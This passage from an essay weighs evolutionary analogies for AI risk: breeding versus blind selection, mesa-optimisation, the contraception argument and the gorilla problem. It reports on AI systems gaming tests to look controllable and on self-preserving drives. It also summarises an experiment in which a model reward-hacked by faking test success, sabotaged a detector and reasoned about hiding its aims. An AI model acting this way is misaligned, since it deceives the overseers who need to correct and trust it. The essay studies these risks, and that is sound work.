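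Boudry and Friederich had already discussed this opacity. For most of history, breeders knew nothing about genes, and the results sometimes surprised them, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. But breeders still knew what they wanted and could discard a plant that didn't provide it, so selection was not blind in the way that favours selfishness.

This is true, but an AI system, unlike a potato, can use its abilities to look safer than it is. Suppose a test measures controllability plus *k* times ability, because more capable systems are better at giving the answers evaluators hope for, and developers rank systems by ability plus this test result. If ability and controllability have a correlation of −0.2, as before, real controllability falls only if *k* is above 4, so a moderately misleading test is still much better than none. If the correlation is −0.6, controllability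 falls once *k* is above about 0.67. How much developers can rely on such tests therefore depends on *k* and the correlation, neither of which anyone has measured for current systems.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI system that understands the selection criteria and pretends to be obedient. They think this makes the evolutionary argument circular, because a system would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide it. This is a good objection to the idea that selection creates schemers from nothing, but functional deception doesn't require such a motive. If a variant happened to behave better in situations that resemble tests, developers would keep it for that reason. People would then trust the system too much, which is dangerous even if it isn't selfish.

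Boudry says that AI companies retrain their models when deception appears, so deceptive models are at a disadvantage. He cites the policy writer Will Rinehart's claim that models have been scoring better on tests of alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits what people want. This is stronger evidence that companies are trying to breed honest systems than that they are succeeding, because retraining removes only the deception that people detect.

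### When AI does more of the selecting

People may also hand the breeder's work to AI. Hendrycks warns that if AI systems run the projects that develop new ones, people will have less influence over how the new systems behave. He expects the systems least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended.

Boudry and Friederich argue that even complete automation would not bring back blind evolution, because an AI system that understood its own design could choose changes by predicting their results, perhaps with more foresight than any human breeder. They ask why a superintelligent system would rely on trial and error when it could plan its own improvement.

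Boudry and Friederich are probably right that such a process would not be blind, but that alone would not make it safe for people. Domestication protects people because the breeders' foresight serves human aims. If an AI system sets the criteria, its foresight serves whatever aims it has, and it could plan harm and bring it about more efficiently than natural selection could. This would be neither a breeder scenario, because people would no longer set the criteria, nor an ecosystem scenario, because the AI system would be in control. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that such scenarios could be dangerous, and say only that natural selection would not be the cause.

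AI judges are likely to have their own biases. KataGo confidently misjudged positions that a beginner could handle. If an AI system scores its possible successors, features that it wrongly favours can spread, just as features that human raters wrongly favour can. Human oversight would catch this only if people could recognise mistakes that the AI judge had missed.

### Telling breeding from blind evolution

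In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other computers to do so. They say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it makes a transition to an ecosystem scenario possible. A single trained system can plan such an act, so autonomous acts by capable agents in 2026 are not in themselves evidence of blind evolution. Evolution also requires systems that tend to act this way to leave more copies that inherit the tendency.

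Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports restricting self-replicating AI, which Boudry favours anyway, but it doesn't help to establish how close an ecosystem scenario is. Neither does their comparison with Wuhan, where COVID-19 was first identified. Boudry objected that the coronavirus had evolved in wild animals for ages, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that people knew how such an outbreak could start and could have done more to prevent it.

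Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter in PNAS, propose a way to judge individual cases. They would check an AI deployment for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting or further training.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, market success or escape from detection.
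- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or cloud computing services.

These properties would show that a loop is evolutionary, but not whether it is blind. The fourth property covers both selection by a benchmark, which might be careful breeding, and selection by escape from detection, which would be close to evolution in the wild. To tell whether a loop is blind, one would also need to know who sets the selection criteria, what they can predict, and whether they can stop reproduction.

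Rana and Singh also want developers to record the descent of prompts, memories, reward models and other parts that pass from one version to the next. These records could help settle who or what exploited whom, because they would show when a misleading trait appeared and which choices made it more common. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the flattery in GPT-4o.

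## Comparing the training of AI with the evolution of humans

A breeder can know exactly which traits she rewarded and still end up with an animal that wants something else. Two well-known comparisons with human evolution suggest that the same could happen with AI, with possibly disastrous results. The first is that natural selection rewarded reproduction but produced people who use contraception. The second is that humans overtook stronger species by being more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI could overtake humans. People often make these comparisons together, but their premises differ, so either could be wrong even if the other is right.

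### The contraception argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives.
2. It produced humans, who can plan and pursue goals.
3. For most people, genetic fitness is not one of those goals. They want things like sex, which used to lead to children, and they use contraception now that they can have sex without having children.
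4. Developers also produce AI systems by rewarding results, without writing goals into the systems directly.

If these claims are true, a trained system may have aims that differ from what its developers rewarded, and nobody may notice until circumstances change. In an early essay on the subject, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined what people would be like if evolution had made them care only about genetic fitness. They would not bother with sex with birth control, and they would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and then kill herself.

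*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) put the argument in technical terms. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through options, such as plans, for ones that score well by an objective represented inside the system. The person who designed the bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap itself isn't, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

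Training can produce a network that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser. Developers choose the base objective, which is the score used in training, but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever the network uses to rank its own options. Inner alignment means making these two objectives match, and outer alignment means making the base objective match what the developers want. On OpenAI's account, GPT-4o's flattery was a failure of outer alignment, because the score itself favoured flattery. Contraception is supposed to illustrate a failure of inner alignment.

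They illustrate inner alignment with a program that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red. A program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same rewards, so training would not favour either. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second program would still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

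A developer could prevent this problem, but would first have to realise that colour might matter. If 5 per cent of the training mazes had a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the program that seeks red things would score 95 per cent and the one that seeks doors would score 100 per cent, so training could favour the one that seeks doors.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the comparison with evolution as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist. They say they don't expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny, and their case does not rest on it.

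Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on it more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", uses human evolution to argue that training won't reliably give an AI system the aims its developers want. They conclude that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The contraception argument bears only on how hard alignment is.

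### Genomes and trained networks

Critics object that evolution did not shape human minds the way developers shape a network. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steve Byrnes compares the human genome to the code engineers write to train an AI system. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities.) A person's lifetime learning then corresponds to training, and the adult to the trained system. Engineers take the place of evolution, but unlike evolution, they can think about what they are writing.

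Byrnes says the evolutionary comparison holds only if an automated search finds a future AGI, the search does most of the design work, and the AGI then works without further help from the search. He doubts that all three conditions will be met. Automated search is good at producing complicated programs that need little computation to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm works by fairly simple principles but needs a lot of computation to run, so he expects people to design it themselves, as they did with aeroplanes.

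This argument is convincing about learning algorithms, but language models fit the three conditions better than Byrnes expected an AGI to. People designed the learning algorithm, but gradient descent found most of what the trained network does, and the released network can answer questions without further training. Byrnes recognised that GPT-3 was a partial exception and doubted that such a system would be enough for AGI. Language models have since become far more capable while mostly keeping this arrangement. He also expects very difficult inner alignment problems on either path, so he doesn't offer his own comparison as reassurance.

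Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) stresses that human evolution involved two levels of learning. Natural selection adjusted genes, which shaped how brains learn and what they find rewarding, and each person's goals came from a lifetime of experience. If a brain makes two small updates per second, which Pope considers a conservative guess, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Selection adjusts the genes only once in that time, and death then erases most of what the brain has learned. In AI training, gradient descent adjusts the network directly at every step.

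Pope also denies that contraception is a case of a trained system misbehaving once it is in use. Modern people grow up in the modern environment rather than moving to it from a prehistoric one, so prehistoric and modern people are more like separate training runs that started from similar code.

This is a good objection to treating contraception as a preview of what happens when a company releases a model. But a woman who was 30 when the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960 had already formed her desires without it, and many such women took it. Pope could reply that people never stop learning, so nothing in their lives corresponds to a model's release. Even so, her desires had always differed from the criterion that shaped her brain, and the difference began to matter when the pill became available.

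AI development can also have two levels. A company that tries several training methods and keeps the one whose models sell best is adjusting something like a genome. Unlike evolution, the company's staff can predict some of the results and examine each model before trying the next method.

### Whether an optimiser's product can know what it was for

Selection could not have favoured people who wanted to maximise their genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. As Hubinger and colleagues pointed out, early humans could not perceive DNA or how their actions affected their fitness. To pursue fitness, they would have needed an innate model of both. Evolution could much more easily connect a person's goals to food and pain, because people experience them directly.

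*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness and a good list of what people would want from an improved dog. Developers can therefore try to connect a concept such as human welfare to a language model's behaviour, which evolution had no way to do with fitness.

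But a system can understand an aim without adopting it, just as a swindler can understand honesty. The same essay acknowledges this and adds that a model could memorise its developers' principles word for word and still be able to play a character who ignores them.

The main differences are these:

| | Evolution of humans | Training of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | Genes, which shape how a brain learns | The network's parameters |
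| Learning between adjustments | A lifetime, or about 1.2 billion updates by Pope's estimate | None, since each adjustment is a step of learning |
| Whether the product can understand the criterion | No, until people discovered natural selection | Often, if developers can describe it in words |
| Who can notice a mismatch and correct it | Nobody | Developers, as far as their tests reveal it |

All four differences weaken the inference from human evolution to AI. The last is the most important for safety, but it depends on how good the tests are. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal workings, so two networks can behave alike in every test while only one is pursuing a goal. Developers can also inspect a network's internals, but nobody can yet identify a large network's goals with confidence.

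### Recent exchanges

Pope concluded that people should stop citing human evolution in forecasts about AI once they understand why it went as it did and find that the causes are absent from AI development. He imagined a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from that company about whether their own cars will explode.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the causes rarely match from one case to the next. The objection is fair, but it does not restore the contraception argument. If contraception arose because selection could influence people's goals only through their genes, it is weak evidence about AI training, which adjusts the whole network. It may still be evidence about features the two processes share, such as rewarding results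 regardless of how they were achieved.

The dispute has continued since the book came out. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) compares the contraception argument to estimating the casualties of a current war from the average of past wars. That estimate might be reasonable before the war begins, but even poor reports from the battlefield matter far more once they are available. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the same issue, a character complains that she was promised empirical evidence about AI but was given another argument about evolution.

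*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also questions whether humans failed by evolution's standard. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, and industrial civilisation led to a population explosion. A species more obsessed with reproduction might have built less and had a smaller population. A commenter replied that people clearly have more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. Both are right, so whether humans failed depends on the standard used. An AI system that achieved a quarter of what its developers wanted might be a useful product or a disaster, depending on what it did instead.

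The essay accepts one weak conclusion, that something produced by selecting for a criterion can have goals other than satisfying that criterion. Another commenter thought the real argument didn't depend on evolution. Developers can learn from a high training score how well a system did on the examples they used, but not how it did so, so they can't be sure how it will behave on very different examples. Evolution is only one piece of evidence for this.

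That version is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anything specific to genes, but it doesn't show that bad aims are likely. Gradient descent doesn't pick evenly among the many networks that would fit the same training data, and it seems to favour those that compute something relatively simple. Whether this helps depends on which rule is simpler. In the maze, "go to the red thing" may well be simpler than "go to the door".

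### An experiment on reward hacking

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks by reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. One trick was to end a program early with a signal that reported success, so that the tests never really ran.

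The researchers first told the model about such tricks, either in specially written documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks they knew were open to cheating, taken from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks.

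In one test, the researchers asked the model to help write software for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. Standard safety training based on human feedback improved its behaviour in chat-like conversations, but some misbehaviour persisted when it carried out tasks.

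The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They think the model had learned from human writing that cheating goes with other kinds of bad conduct, and that permission to cheat weakened that association.

Training therefore produced traits that nobody had rewarded, as the contraception argument predicts, but the cause was probably quite different. People use contraception because they want sex, which used to go along with reproduction. Sabotaging a detector did not usually go along with passing programming tests, and the same rewards had very different effects when the instructions changed. Evolution has no counterpart to telling an organism that a behaviour is acceptable, so anyone relying on the evolutionary comparison would probably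 not have thought of this remedy.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary development, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks on which the tricks worked. The 12 per cent comes from a single scenario they designed. The misbehaviour was also fairly easy to detect because the model often stated its bad intentions in its reasoning, and a model that didn't would be harder to catch.

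Gradient descent was blind, because nothing in it represented sabotage or predicted that cheating would lead to it. The developers running it, however, looked for side effects, found some they had not expected, and changed the training. No one could correct evolution in this way when humans invented contraception. So human evolution shows that a blind optimiser can produce a planner with different aims, but it is a poor guide to how often developers will let that happen.

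Developers' foresight has limits, however. A tiger's bright orange coat works as camouflage because deer can't easily tell orange from green. Similarly, an equally conspicuous trait in an AI system can survive training if developers don't think to test for it, or if they misjudge it as Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged programs.

### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the phrase "gorilla problem" for a different worry. Boudry and Friederich summarise it in their discussion of Hendrycks. Its premises are:

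1. Humans dominate other species mainly because of their intelligence, not their strength or speed.
2. As a result, the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide to do.
3. AI systems may become substantially more intelligent than humans.
4. What intelligence did for humans in relation to gorillas, it could do for AI systems in relation to humans.

If so, people's future could depend on the goodwill of machines. As early as 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

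Good evidence supports the first two premises. Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals. Apart from endurance running, humans have no great physical advantages. Gorillas are much stronger, and their ancestors separated from ours only about ten million years ago.

The fourth premise is harder to assess, partly because individual intelligence was not enough to make humans dominant. A person alone in a forest with no tools or education would not dominate many gorillas. Pope argues that human power grew so quickly because people began to pass on what they had learned, while their brains changed very little. He estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Some other animals also pass on learned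 skills, as chimpanzees do with tools, but humans do so far more.

Pope uses this to argue against expecting a similar leap in AI. Humans had been losing nearly everything they learned when they died, so they gained enormously once they could pass some of it on. AI developers already use most of their computing power to train large models, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. He does think AI could improve quickly in other ways, for example by doing AI research or seeking out its own training data.

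That is a reason to doubt that AI will rise as quickly as humans did, but a weaker reason to doubt the gorilla problem itself, because a gradual rise could still leave humans less powerful than AI. AI systems also learn from the written record of human culture, so they don't need to rebuild it from nothing, and a company can run many copies of a system at once.

Another objection, made by some AI researchers, including Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, is that humans seek dominance because they evolved by natural selection, and that machines built in another way would have no such drive. One reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent some of the same reasons for acting. Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent continues to exist, so an AI system may try to preserve itself unless its builders prevent this. Boudry and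 Friederich leave this reply outside the scope of their paper criticizing Hendrycks's case.

The gorilla problem doesn't require hostility either. People who clear a forest for farmland may have nothing against the gorillas that live there. But the more intelligent side must want something that conflicts with what the other side needs and have the means to get it, and a chess program meets neither condition.

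The largest difference between the two cases is that gorillas did not design humans. They could not decide what humans would want, keep them out of certain places, or choose not to create them. People can do all of these things with AI, at least for now. The comparison is therefore more useful for understanding a world where people have already lost control of AI than for estimating how likely they are to lose it.

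### What harmful blind processes show about AI

The winner in the gorilla problem gets its advantage from intelligence, which lets it model the world and plan. Cases in which viruses harm people therefore neither support nor refute the gorilla problem. The rabies virus doesn't plan, so we can't learn from it what a better planner than humans could do. Dangerous viruses also don't rule out dangerous planners, since both could exist in the same world.

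Such cases support the claim by Müller and colleagues that AI could become dangerous before it matches human intelligence. One clear example of mindless harm proves that harm doesn't require intelligence, so it is a mistake to think AI is safe until it can outthink people.

Some blind processes exploit people's biases without having any abilities of their own. A virus needs a way into the body, but beliefs about witches relied on the abilities of the people who held them. An AI system of modest ability could likewise do harm mainly through what it led people to do, and limiting what the system can do by itself would not be enough to prevent that.

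This does not show how much more dangerous intelligence would make such a system. Malaria kills more people each year than murderers do, although the parasite cannot think. But that comparison doesn't measure the effect of intelligence, because parasites and murderers also differ in number, in how they reach their victims and in how hard people try to stop them. A better test would compare two systems that had the same aims, access and resources and differed only in their ability to plan.

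The effect would probably vary from case to case. Planning would help a tumour survive adaptive therapy, but extra search did not help the Go adversary beyond a certain point. In a game of Chicken, intelligence could make an opponent less dangerous, because a driver who understands that she might die can decide to swerve.
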